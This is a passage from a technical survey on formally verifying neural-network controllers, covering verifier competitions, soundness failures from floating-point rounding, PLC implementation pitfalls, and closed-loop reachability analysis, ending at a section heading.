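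Splitting inputs doesn't always lead to a proof, even with unlimited time. If the requirement were y ≤ 2, the three on-off cases above would still prove it. But any piece that includes the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1 has a bound slightly above 2, however small the piece is, because x₁ − x₂ can be positive or negative within it. This problem arises only when the limit equals the network's maximum output, and engineers can often avoid it by setting a slightly looser limit.

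α,β-CROWN starts with the steps that need the least computation. It first searches for a counterexample, using gradients to push many trial inputs towards a violation. If it finds none, it runs linear relaxation once on the whole problem. If that is inconclusive, it splits the problem into pieces, and its GPU implementation can process tens of thousands of them at the same time. If time runs out before it has dealt with them all, the answer is "don't know".

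Some engineers want the full range of outputs rather than a yes-or-no answer. Everett describes a method that uses test runs to reduce the work of finding that range. If the bounds for one piece lie inside the range of outputs that the test runs have already reached, the program does not split that piece further, because doing so cannot tighten the overall range.

### What the tools can prove

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, and it now runs them all on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" earns nothing.

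Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN came first, and NeuralSAT, which uses an SMT-style search, came second. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear relaxation with branch and bound, running on GPUs.

The table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN solved, either with a proof or with a counterexample.

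| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| LinearizeNN | Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ml4acopf | Predicting power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 63 of 69 |
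| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| ViT | Classifying images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

These results are encouraging for controller verification. The first attempts to verify the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all of them with a limit of about two minutes each. The Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU benchmarks involve checking certificate functions, which can prove that a control system is safe or stable for all time. However, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to solve all of Cersyve, and the only one with results on LSNC-ReLU.

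The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The ViT networks are smaller than the LinearizeNN ones, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 62.5% of their problems. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to vary. How many inputs can vary, and by how much, probably matters more.

The table also exaggerates the gap between control and images. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks exclude problems that simple linear relaxation could already prove, so their scores cover only the harder problems. A typical image property may be easier to prove.

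LinearizeNN also shows how to make a camera-based controller easier to verify. The original controller steers an aircraft using pictures of the taxiway. The benchmark puts an image-generating network in front of it, which reduces the inputs to four: the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scenery. But a proof then covers only the pictures that the generator can produce.

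### Power-grid networks

Electricity grid operators must set their generators so that supply meets demand without overloading equipment. The best settings are the solution to AC optimal power flow, a demanding optimisation problem. As in approximate MPC, a neural network can learn to predict the solution, but its prediction may break a limit that a true solution would respect.

The ml4acopf benchmark checks four kinds of limit:

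- The power entering each point of the grid must balance the power leaving it.
- The flow on each line must stay within the line's thermal limit.
- Each generator must stay within its output range.
- Voltages must stay within their allowed range.

The competition's specification format had no sines or cosines, so the designers could not write these checks in it directly. Instead, they added a second part to the network that calculates how far the predicted settings violate each limit. The verifier then only has to show that each violation stays below a tolerance, but to do so it must bound sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids (smooth S-shaped functions) as well as ReLUs.

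α,β-CROWN proved 58 of the 69 properties and found counterexamples to 5. Each counterexample is a pattern of demand for which the predicted settings break a limit by more than the tolerance. PyRAT solved 39 problems and another tool, NNV, solved 17, so success on this benchmark depends much more on the tool than it does on ACAS Xu.

Each property covers small changes around one pattern of demand known to have a valid solution. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that these changes do not exactly follow physical laws. They also chose the size of the changes and the tolerance so that a simple search would not easily find a counterexample. Solving 91% of the problems is therefore good evidence that tools can handle the mathematics, but weak evidence that a grid could rely on such a network across a whole day's demand.

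### The 2026 competition

The results of the next competition came out in July 2026. It had 11 teams, 13 ranked tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN won again, followed by a newcomer called vibecheck, then PyRAT and NeuralSAT. A deliberately basic tool, which searches for a counterexample and then applies linear relaxation without splitting, came ninth.

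The competition also introduced a new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0. Unlike the old one, it can express nonlinear constraints and properties that involve more than one network. It should help with control requirements, which are often nonlinear. One of the new extended benchmarks, on nonlinear adaptive cruise control, is available only in this format.

Engineers using the old format could get around some of its limits by changing the network. The tank's requirement u ≥ 2(x − 57) compares the output with the input, which the old format could not express. The LinearizeNN designers dealt with the same problem by passing the inputs through to the output. For the tank, an extra layer can calculate

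v = u − 2(x − 57)

so that the property becomes v ≥ 0. From 57 to 60 degrees both neurons of the fan network are on and u is 10, so v is at least 4. Below 57 degrees any fan setting will do, so the property holds.

### Checking the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and may have bugs. In the 2026 competition, a bug made the verifier Agate submit invalid counterexamples, and it came last. Invalid counterexamples are easy to detect, because anyone can run the network on the proposed input. A false "safe" verdict is much harder to detect. The organisers can penalise one if another tool produces a valid counterexample, but nobody will notice the error if every tool misses the violation.

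Two of the benchmarks, SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, have known answers for this reason. Every problem in SoundnessBench has a hidden counterexample that standard searches are meant to miss. In 2025, the tool CORA wrongly reported 18 of these problems as safe, and NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12. α,β-CROWN solved all 50, but its developers had also designed the benchmark.

The official scoring gave CORA and NeuralSAT points for those answers. It accepted only counterexamples that also violated the property on the organisers' own machine. Different computers round numbers slightly differently, so a counterexample found on one machine may narrowly fail to violate the property on another. The organisers also published a second set of scores that allowed a tolerance of one millionth and counted the same answers as errors.

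The choice of rule also changed the CIFAR-100 result. NNV reported 190 of the 200 problems as safe, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so their results must have conflicted on at least 19 problems. NNV came first on this benchmark under the strict rule, but with the tolerance it received 19 penalties and scored zero. One of NNV's methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the contradictions.

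With the tolerance, α,β-CROWN and nnenum were the only tools with no wrong answers or missing counterexamples on the regular benchmarks. SobolBox, which works by sampling, had 437, and its developer describes its "safe" answers as unsound. It also solved 57 of the 69 power-grid problems, the second-highest number, so a high score alone is not a reason to trust a tool.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly, but it earns full points if it comes within 0.0001 of violating the output limits. Such a near miss does not count against a tool that reported "safe", so two contradictory answers can both earn points. This is fair to the competitors, but a safety engineer should treat the disagreement as a warning that the network is very close to the limit, and ask for a larger margin.

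A simple safeguard is to run the network on sample inputs and compare the results with the verifier's bounds, as the tool ACT does. If a verifier gave an upper bound of 1.9 for the two-neuron network's output, a single run at x₁ = 1 would show that the bound is wrong.

A stronger approach is proof production, in which the verifier outputs a proof for a separate program to check. For the two-neuron network, the proof would be the three final cases from branch and bound. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and that each inequality follows. A real proof may have very many cases, but the checker can be much simpler than the verifier and therefore easier to trust. Kaulen and colleagues make mandatory proofs a long-term goal for the competition. The 2026 rules require evidence only from tools that report a violation.

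Proofs may become more important as AI systems write more of the verifiers. A team at Stony Brook University built the verifier vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It placed second in a competition, which suggests that it works well but cannot show that all of its "safe" answers are right.

### What a network property leaves open

A property proved for a network covers only a specified set of inputs, and the plant can move outside that set. Suppose the two-neuron network controls a plant in which x₂ stays at 0 and the next value of x₁ is 0.6y. From x₁ = 1 the network outputs 2, so x₁ becomes 1.2. The next output is 2.4, which takes x₁ to 1.44, and the third output is 2.88, which exceeds the limit of 2.5. The proof was correct, but it covered only values of x₁ from −1 to 1, and x₁ left that range after the first command.

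If the next value of x₁ is 0.5y instead, the system is safe. The output y is always between 0 and 2, so x₁ stays between 0 and 1 and the limit always holds. But an engineer who has proved only that y ≤ 2.5 knows only that the next x₁ is at most 1.25. That bound is outside the range the proof covers, so the engineer has to go back to the verifier and prove that y ≤ 2.

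## Checking the code that runs on the industrial controller

A verifier analyses a file that describes the trained network, but the plant gets its commands from a program on another computer. In process plants, this is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats one program at a steady pace. A proof about the file applies to the plant only if the PLC program computes the same function as the network in the file.

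*ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes the scan cycle of a PLC. The PLC first copies all the sensor readings into memory, where they stay fixed for the rest of the cycle. It then runs the program on those copies and sends the results to the valves and motors. Finally, it handles communications and resets a watchdog timer, which signals a fault if a cycle takes too long. A cycle usually lasts 1 to 100 milliseconds.

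On a PLC, a neural network is just a few nested loops. For each neuron i, the program goes through the neurons j of the previous layer and repeats

temp := temp + previous[j] * weights[j, i]

It then adds the bias and applies the ReLU.

### How the program can differ from the network

Someone has to translate the network from the training software into the PLC's language, and into ONNX, the format that most verifiers read. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified. Mistakes can be hard to notice. If a programmer writes weights[i, j] instead of weights[j, i] between two layers of eight neurons, the program still runs because the matrix is square, but it computes a different network.

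The program also has to prepare the network's inputs. Suppose a PLC stores temperatures as integers in tenths of a degree, so that 30.9 degrees is stored as 309. In many programming languages, dividing the integer 309 by the integer 10 gives 30, so the fan network leaves the fan off instead of setting it to 0.9.

Whole numbers can also overflow. A signed 16-bit integer can hold values up to 32,767. If a program stores 44.5 degrees as 4,450 hundredths and multiplies it by 10, the result typically wraps around to −21,036 instead of 44,500. A ReLU turns any negative number into zero, so the controller could switch off the fan while the tank is hot.

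Engineers often quantise a network's weights, which means storing them with fewer digits to save memory and time. This can break the thermostat network, whose two neurons switch on at 45 and 45.01 degrees. If the device stores each threshold in 8 bits, as a multiple of 0.25, both become 45. The two neurons then always cancel, so the fan never starts and the tank overheats.

A proof about the closed loop assumes that commands arrive on time. If running the network makes the controller's scan cycle overrun, the plant keeps the old command for longer than the proof assumes. A feedforward network does a fixed amount of computation, which makes its running time easier to predict, but an engineer still has to measure that time on the device. The network verifiers in VNN-COMP do not check timing.

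### When rounding breaks a guarantee

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order of a sum and the precision used can both change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the next number the format can hold is 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, the result is 1 in either order.

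In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point errors to defeat MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They started with images that MIPVerify had declared robust and dimmed each one until MIPVerify only just still declared it robust. They then searched nearby for an image that the network almost misclassified, and changed its pixels at random by less than a millionth of their range. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the same networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out.

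These attacks exploit cases where a guarantee only just holds. Near 44.5 degrees, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are only about 0.000004 degrees apart, so ordinary rounding is unlikely to matter to a controller with a comfortable margin. But Jia and Rinard warn that an improvised margin is not a guarantee, because a network can greatly amplify small errors.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) deliberately built networks that do this. Each contains a neuron that computes a sum like the one above and whose output depends on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The team tried ten verifier set-ups, including several from the CROWN family, and two of the hidden faults escaped all ten. This is a serious risk for a plant owner who buys a trained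 network from an outside supplier.

According to Szász and colleagues, a verifier's bounds become reliable again if the verifier follows the device's exact order of operations, precision and rounding. This is difficult for a graphics processor, which adds many numbers in parallel and may change the order from run to run. A PLC that runs the loop above adds numbers one at a time in a fixed order, so it is probably one of the easier devices to match.

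### The CERN cooling tower

The Large Hadron Collider needs chilled water, and its cooling towers get rid of the heat by spraying hot water down through rising air. Each tower has three modes. In ventilation mode, a fan drives the air. In showering mode, the fan is off and the air rises naturally. In bypass mode, the water skips the spray. The controller chooses the mode and the fan speed. It is designed to keep the outlet water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible.

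CERN's network imitates MPC, which would need more memory and computing power than a small industrial controller has. It reads three temperatures and has four hidden layers of eight neurons. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023), Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues checked six properties of it:

- **Modes:** some combination of temperatures leads to each of the three modes.
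- **Fan speeds:** some combination leads to each of four speed ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%.
- **Fan limits:** in ventilation mode, the fan always runs at between 60% and 100%.
- **Monotonicity:** if the tower is in ventilation mode and all the temperatures rise, it stays in that mode.
- **Softmax overflow:** none of the outputs that represent the modes is ever negative.
- **Robustness:** a slight change in the temperatures does not change the mode.

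This network was a preliminary version of the one that CERN intended to put into production. All six properties concern the network alone, and the team left the closed loop to future work.

The team compared four approaches. PLCverif, a tool developed at CERN, reads the PLC program itself and passes it to a model checker, which looks for any run that violates a stated condition. The team used the model checker CBMC, which unrolls the program's loops a fixed number of times and turns the result into one large logical formula. The check covered two scan cycles because the robustness condition compares one cycle with the next. This limit matters little here because the network keeps no memory, so a result that holds for every input in one cycle also holds in later cycles.

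The second approach used Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, and the third used nnenum, a specialised network verifier. The fourth was to test every combination of inputs. The table gives the times in seconds for the first three approaches, and its first two rows are averages over several checks.

| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modes | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 | Yes |
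| Fan speeds | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 | Yes |
| Fan limits | 2,469 | 1,049 | not possible | Yes |
| Monotonicity | 144 | 727 | under 1 | Yes |
| Softmax overflow | 11 | not possible | not possible | No |
| Robustness | 3,517 | 2,820 | not possible | Yes |

The counterexamples in the first two rows are desirable. The team used the tools to try to prove that a mode or speed range could never occur, so each counterexample is a set of temperatures that produces it. But the counterexample to the fan limits shows a fault, because the network can choose ventilation with a fan speed outside the permitted range. The team confirmed this by running the PLC program in Siemens's simulator. The monotonicity result also shows behaviour that the engineers did not want.

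The robustness property was bound to fail because any controller that switches between modes has a border where a small change in temperature changes the mode. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the resulting counterexamples to show engineers where these borders are.

The overflow result is weaker than it looks because a check for negative outputs would probably miss an overflow in softmax. Softmax turns the scores for the modes into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, e¹⁰⁰ is too large to store, so standard floating-point arithmetic records it as infinity. Dividing infinity by infinity then gives "not a number", which is not negative. Many programs avoid the problem by first subtracting the largest score from every score, so 100, 99 and 98 become 0, −1 and −2, which give the same shares.

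The conditions printed in the paper also contradict one another. Fan speed runs from 0 to 100 in one condition and from 0 to 1 in another, and ventilation is mode 0 in one and mode 2 in another. The fan-limits condition is missing a "not". These may only be printing errors, since the team published its code separately, but such mistakes are easy to make when turning a requirement into code.

### Choosing between the four approaches

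nnenum was by far the fastest tool, but it needed the most preparation. The team had to copy the weights out of the PLC program by hand and convert them to ONNX. They also had to remove the softmax, which nnenum could not handle. That does not affect the choice of mode, because the highest score is still the highest without it. Splitting the network did more damage. nnenum accepted only one output, so the team made one network for the mode and another for the fan speed. According to the results table, nnenum could then no longer check the fan limits, which involve both. The team also tried α,β-CROWN and another verifier, but gave up because of compatibility and reproducibility problems.

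PLCverif could express all six properties and worked on the PLC program using the program's own number types. At the average speeds in the table, the full set of checks took almost 13 hours. Fink and colleagues conclude from the literature and from CERN's experience that model checking is not suitable for deep networks or networks with many inputs. But it can find errors that the translation into code has introduced.

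Exhaustive testing took 288 seconds for all six properties together. The team limited each of the three temperatures to a range and rounded it to a tenth of a degree, which left 51, 41 and 131 possible values, or 273,921 combinations. If the PLC program applies the same ranges and rounding before it runs the network, testing every combination proves whether the properties hold. This testing would find the notch in the fan network at 44.5 degrees, which the whole-degree tests missed.

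This method works for a network of any size, although each test takes longer on a larger one. The number of inputs and their resolution affect the total time much more. At the same speed, testing would take 8 hours with a fourth input of 100 values, and 33 days with a fifth like it. If the three temperatures were measured to a hundredth of a degree, testing would take about three days.

The CERN tests ran in Python and did not use the PLC's number types, so they could not rule out that the controller behaves differently on the device. Running the same tests on the PLC would remove much of that doubt. At one input combination per 10-millisecond scan, testing all 273,921 combinations would take about 46 minutes. For a controller with so few inputs, these tests may be more convincing than any of the verifiers.

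Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend using PLCverif as long as it can handle the verification, then switching to a network verifier and checking its counterexamples in a simulator. But the simulator can only expose false alarms. If the network verifier wrongly reports "safe" because the PLC program differs from the file it checked, there is no counterexample to simulate.

CERN has continued this research, but the 2025 review by Fink and colleagues does not report that the tower network went into service. The review describes the tower study as previous work and mentions an ongoing study of the robustness of a network that helps align crystal collimators, which are devices in the collider. Fink and colleagues also plan to take the first steps towards applying new functional safety standards to CERN's neural network projects.

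### Verifying quantised networks

Quantisation can cause faults, but it can also make verification match the device's behaviour more closely. Sums of whole numbers do not depend on the order of addition, as long as nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest quantising a network so that the verifier and the device compute the same result. This requires different tools, because most verifiers treat weights and signals as real numbers. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) calls exact arithmetic an unrealistic assumption for computers and defines separate verification problems for different kinds of arithmetic.

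Another option is to verify the original network and then prove that the quantised one stays close to it. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) describes methods that check whether two networks agree within a tolerance. The tank's fan must run at 2(x − 57) or more, and between 57 and 60 degrees the original network exceeds this by at least 4 units. A quantised version is therefore safe if its output is always within 4 units of the original's. The quantised thermostat would fail this test, because its output differs from the original's by 10 at every temperature above 45.01 degrees.

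Researchers are also studying the arithmetic the code uses. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) address floating-point programs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the error that quantisation adds.

### Verifying the rest of the PLC program

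The network is only one part of the PLC program. Other code reads the sensors, handles alarms and decides when the network's command applies. Tools for checking this code are more mature than tools for checking networks. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025), by a team from CERN, TU Wien and the German accelerator centre GSI, describes using PLCverif on a complete program that keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams. The program contains no neural network. GSI wrote the requirements, one CERN group wrote the program, and another verified it. They found discrepancies between the program and the requirements and corrected them.

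Some functions in that program came from Siemens, which hides their code. The team worked out their behaviour from the manual and a simulator, then wrote replacements that PLCverif could read. The replacement for one function, which checks that a device has responded to a command in time, is about 100 lines long. The replacements match the originals in every scenario the team simulated, but the proof of the whole program also depends on them matching in all other cases.

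Timers and counters carry information from one scan to the next, so checking two scans isn't enough for programs that use them. ESBMC-PLC+, the tool built by Dantas and colleagues, can prove properties for any number of scans. To do this, it shows that a property holds for the first k scans, and that whenever it has held for k scans in a row, it also holds in the next. Its developers report that, on programs with timers, it was 400 to 2,000 times faster than one of the other model checkers available in PLCverif.

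ESBMC-PLC+ cannot yet handle decimal numbers or arrays in ladder diagrams, the most widely used PLC notation, so it could not check a typical neural network written that way. It accepts both in Structured Text, which is closer to ordinary programming languages, but only one of the 18 programs in its evaluation used Structured Text. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (2026) provides test programs for such tools, but these are also ladder diagrams.

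## Proving the closed loop safe for a limited time

A proof about the network alone does not show which states the plant will reach, even when the program on the device matches the network exactly. Reachability analysis computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach within a given time from any allowed starting state. If that set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for that time, provided the plant equations are right.

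### One turn of the loop

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe the calculation for a digital controller that holds each command until the next reading. It begins with a set that contains all the starting states and repeats four steps for every hold:

1. Bound the commands that the network can give for the states in the set.
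2. Pair the states with the commands, keeping as much as possible of the link between them.
3. Push the pairs through the plant equations, with the command constant and with every allowed disturbance. This gives one set for the whole hold and another for its last moment.
4. Compare the set for the whole hold with the unsafe states, then start the next hold from the set for its last moment.

Suppose the tank starts between 45 and 50 degrees and the controller reads its temperature once a minute. The fan runs at full speed for the first three minutes, which cools the tank to between 39 and 44 degrees. In the fourth minute the fan setting is 9 for a tank at 39 degrees and 10 for one at 40 or above, and the true range at the end is 37.5 to 42 degrees. A program that stores only the range of temperatures and the range of fan settings has to allow for a tank at 39 degrees with the fan at 10, and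 for one at 44 degrees with the fan at 9, so it calculates a range of 37 to 42.5 degrees. Neither combination can occur, but the program starts the fifth minute from this wider range.

### Why the enclosure grows

In the tank this costs half a degree at each end. In other systems, the error compounds until the result is useless. Take the plant

x' = x + 0.5u

where x' is the next state, with the network

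u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

The network computes −x, so each step halves the state. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies within about 0.03 of zero after five steps.

Now suppose the program keeps only the ranges. Both x and u lie between −1 and 1, so x' lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The bound grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step. After five steps it is 7.59, about 240 times too large, although the bound on the network's output was exact at the first step. All of the error arises because the program discards the fact that u is negative whenever x is positive.

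Linear relaxation keeps part of that link. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and ReLU(−x) lies between −0.5x and −0.5x + 0.5. Subtracting one from the other puts u within 0.5 of −x. Substituting this into the plant equation gives

0.5x − 0.25 ≤ x' ≤ 0.5x + 0.25

so x' lies between −0.75 and 0.75. The bound now shrinks by a factor of 0.75 a step and reaches 0.24 after five. It is still about eight times too large, but it is going in the right direction, and an engineer could use it to prove that the system settles.

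### Shapes for the sets

The shape that the program uses to store a set determines how much of the link is kept. A box, which stores one interval for each quantity, needs the least computation but loses the link completely.

A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared factors that range from −1 to 1. In the example, x = a and u = −a + 0.5b, where b stands for the error in the linear bounds. Because a appears in both expressions, half of it cancels when the program adds half of u to x, leaving 0.5a + 0.25b. In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Zonotopes are always convex, so they enclose curved or bent sets loosely.

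A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the factors, so it can follow a curve. Kochdumper and colleagues replace each ReLU with a quadratic and add an interval to cover the error. For inputs between −1 and 1, their formula gives 0.25(x + 1)², and ReLU(x) is between 0 and 0.25 below this curve. In the scalar loop, the squared terms from the two neurons cancel, so u lies within 0.25 of −x.

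| Treatment of the command | Factor per step | Bound after 5 steps | Bound after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the state | 1.5 | 7.59 | 57.7 |
| Linear bounds | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.056 |
| Quadratic bounds | 0.625 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Exact | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Most plants also have nonlinear equations with no exact solution. Many tools enclose their motion with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the error. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point, so it can be inaccurate over a wide set of states. For example, the series for 1/(1 + x²), a term that appears in some models of damping, is 1 − x² + x⁴ − x⁶ + …. At x = 2 the true value is 0.2, but the series gives 13 if it stops at x⁴ and −51 if it stops at x⁶. Adding terms increases the error because the series converges only for x between −1 and 1.

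*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead uses polynomials fitted to the whole range. On an oscillator with this kind of damping, the Taylor enclosure diverged at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev version proved that the system stayed within its limits and settled. On most of the test systems, the largest starting set the method could handle grew by a modest 2% to 22%. The gain was 67% for one network controller and zero for plants whose equations are already polynomials. The proofs apply only to a step-by-step approximation of the plant, and only at the sampling instants. Covering the continuous motion requires two more error bounds, which existing software can supply.

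The choice of shape can matter less than published comparisons suggest. In 2022, Kochdumper and colleagues reported that their method took 3 seconds on a model of a car steering to a target, while JuliaReach took 93 and Sherlock took 526. They took the other tools' times from earlier papers, which used different computers. On a similar benchmark in the 2026 competition, where every tool ran on the same hardware, JuliaReach took 7 seconds and CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, took 8.

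### Splitting the starting set

Cutting the starting set into pieces tightens every bound, and a verifier can process the pieces in parallel. In the scalar loop with linear bounds, one cut at zero is enough to make the bounds exact, because each ReLU is then either on or off throughout each piece and the pieces never cross zero at later steps.

Splitting helps much less when a method ignores the link between state and command, because it only delays the growth of the bound. Each of 100 equal pieces starts 0.02 wide. The centre of each piece halves at each step, as it should, but the width still grows by a factor of 1.5. After five steps, the overall bound is about 0.11 instead of 7.59. After fifteen steps, each piece is almost 9 wide and the proof fails again.

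The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Cutting the range of each of four quantities into 100 parts makes 100 million pieces. Tools therefore cut only where it helps most, as branch and bound does for a single network.

### Working backwards

Reachability analysis can also work backward from the unsafe states to find the earlier states that lead to them. If none of those is an allowed starting state, the system is safe.

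A disturbance makes this question ambiguous. Suppose the scalar loop becomes x' = 0.5x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1, and any state of 0.7 or more is unsafe. From x = 1.2, the next state *may* be unsafe, because the largest disturbance brings it to 0.7. From x = 1.6, it *must* be unsafe, because even the most favourable disturbance leaves it at 0.7. A safety proof has to avoid every state from which the system may reach the unsafe set, so the program can compute a set that is too large but must not leave any of these states out. To prove that the system arrives at a goal, the program needs states from which it must arrive. It can miss some of them, but it must not include any that don't belong.

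Going backwards through a network is harder than going forwards, because many different inputs can produce the same command. The program also has to start from the whole operating region, and bounds over such a large region are loose. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) tightens them by repeating the calculation. Each pass gives a smaller region that still contains all the relevant states, and the next pass uses it to get tighter bounds. On a six-state model of a rotating aircraft, this made the final set about 200 times smaller.

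Their method then combines forward and backward analysis. For the steered car, it runs 47 steps forwards from the start and 3 steps backwards from the goal or the unsafe set, then compares the results. With the largest of three controllers, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds. The combined method took 794 seconds, of which 385 went to proving that the car reaches the goal and 409 to proving that it avoids the unsafe states. The combined method was slower than forward analysis on the easiest benchmark, and it took about twice as long as forward analysis to prove both properties for the rotating aircraft. Adding a few backward steps is therefore worth trying when forward analysis is slow, but it does not always save time.

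For recurrent networks, the set must also include the network's memory. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute exact forward and backward reachable sets. They use hybrid zonotopes, which add factors that can only be −1 or 1 to record whether each ReLU is on or off. Because each such factor can double the number of combinations, an engineer can set a limit, and the method then treats only some neurons exactly and uses linear bounds for the others.

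### What the tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, the competition that supplied the cruise control requirement, is the best public source of information on these tools. In 2026 it tested four tools on 12 benchmarks. The networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues stress that the competition aims to show what the tools can do rather than rank them.

The table gives the time in seconds that each tool took to prove the requirement. A dash means that the tool reported no result.

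| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Car steering to a target | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | violation |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unresolved | 67 | 825 | – |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | unresolved | – |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | unresolved | – |
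| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Spacecraft docking | unresolved | – | unresolved | – |

Cruise control is now easy to verify, but results for the quadrotor can still depend heavily on the tool. The quadrotor model has twelve states, and the controller has to bring it to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within 5 seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the starting range of each position and velocity a hundredfold.

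No tool has solved spacecraft docking. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that rises with its distance from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Sasaki and colleagues blame the difficulty on this nonlinear requirement, the only one in the competition. The starting set probably adds to the difficulty. At the nearest allowed start, 99 metres from the target, the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second, and the fastest allowed starting speed is 0.396. The spacecraft can therefore start less than 2% below the limit, so even a slightly loose enclosure will cross it. JuliaReach could prove the requirement after halving the range of starting velocities.

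Each turn of the loop adds error, so the number of turns also matters. The cruise control benchmark takes 50 turns. In another benchmark, a cart balances a pole for 10 seconds and its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the loop turns 500 times. CORA was the only tool to prove anything about the cart benchmark, and only after cutting each starting range to 40% of its original width.

All these proofs begin with small sets of starting states. The steered car starts in a square 0.05 units wide, with its direction known to within 0.01 radians. Covering a region of 10 by 10 units would take 40,000 such squares, or about 89 hours at CORA's speed, for that one direction and one narrow range of speeds. Each time in the table is therefore the time needed to prove one manoeuvre safe. Covering a whole operating region requires many such proofs or a different method.

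The tools do not seem to be advancing quickly on these problems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results for five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. NNV did not return in 2026, and the verdicts of the other four were essentially unchanged. The main difference was that JuliaReach became faster, for instance cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

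### When two tools model the loop differently

Three tools proved the single pendulum safe, but immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct because immrax analyses a different system, in which the network updates its command continuously, whereas the benchmark's controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Under continuous feedback, a pendulum that starts at one corner of the starting set fails to enter the safe range within half a second.

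The difference can also go the other way. The tank with the fan would settle smoothly under continuous feedback, but it never settles with a reading every ten minutes. Readers of a closed-loop proof should therefore check whether the model assumes continuous or sampled feedback. The 0.1-second cruise control result, for example, is the fastest in the table but does not cover the digital controller that the benchmark describes.

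A second disagreement, on the attitude control benchmark, is harder to interpret. In this benchmark, a rigid body must avoid a set of unsafe orientations. Three tools proved that it does, but the competition report lists the result of the fourth, immrax, as a violation in its table and as a proof in its text.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

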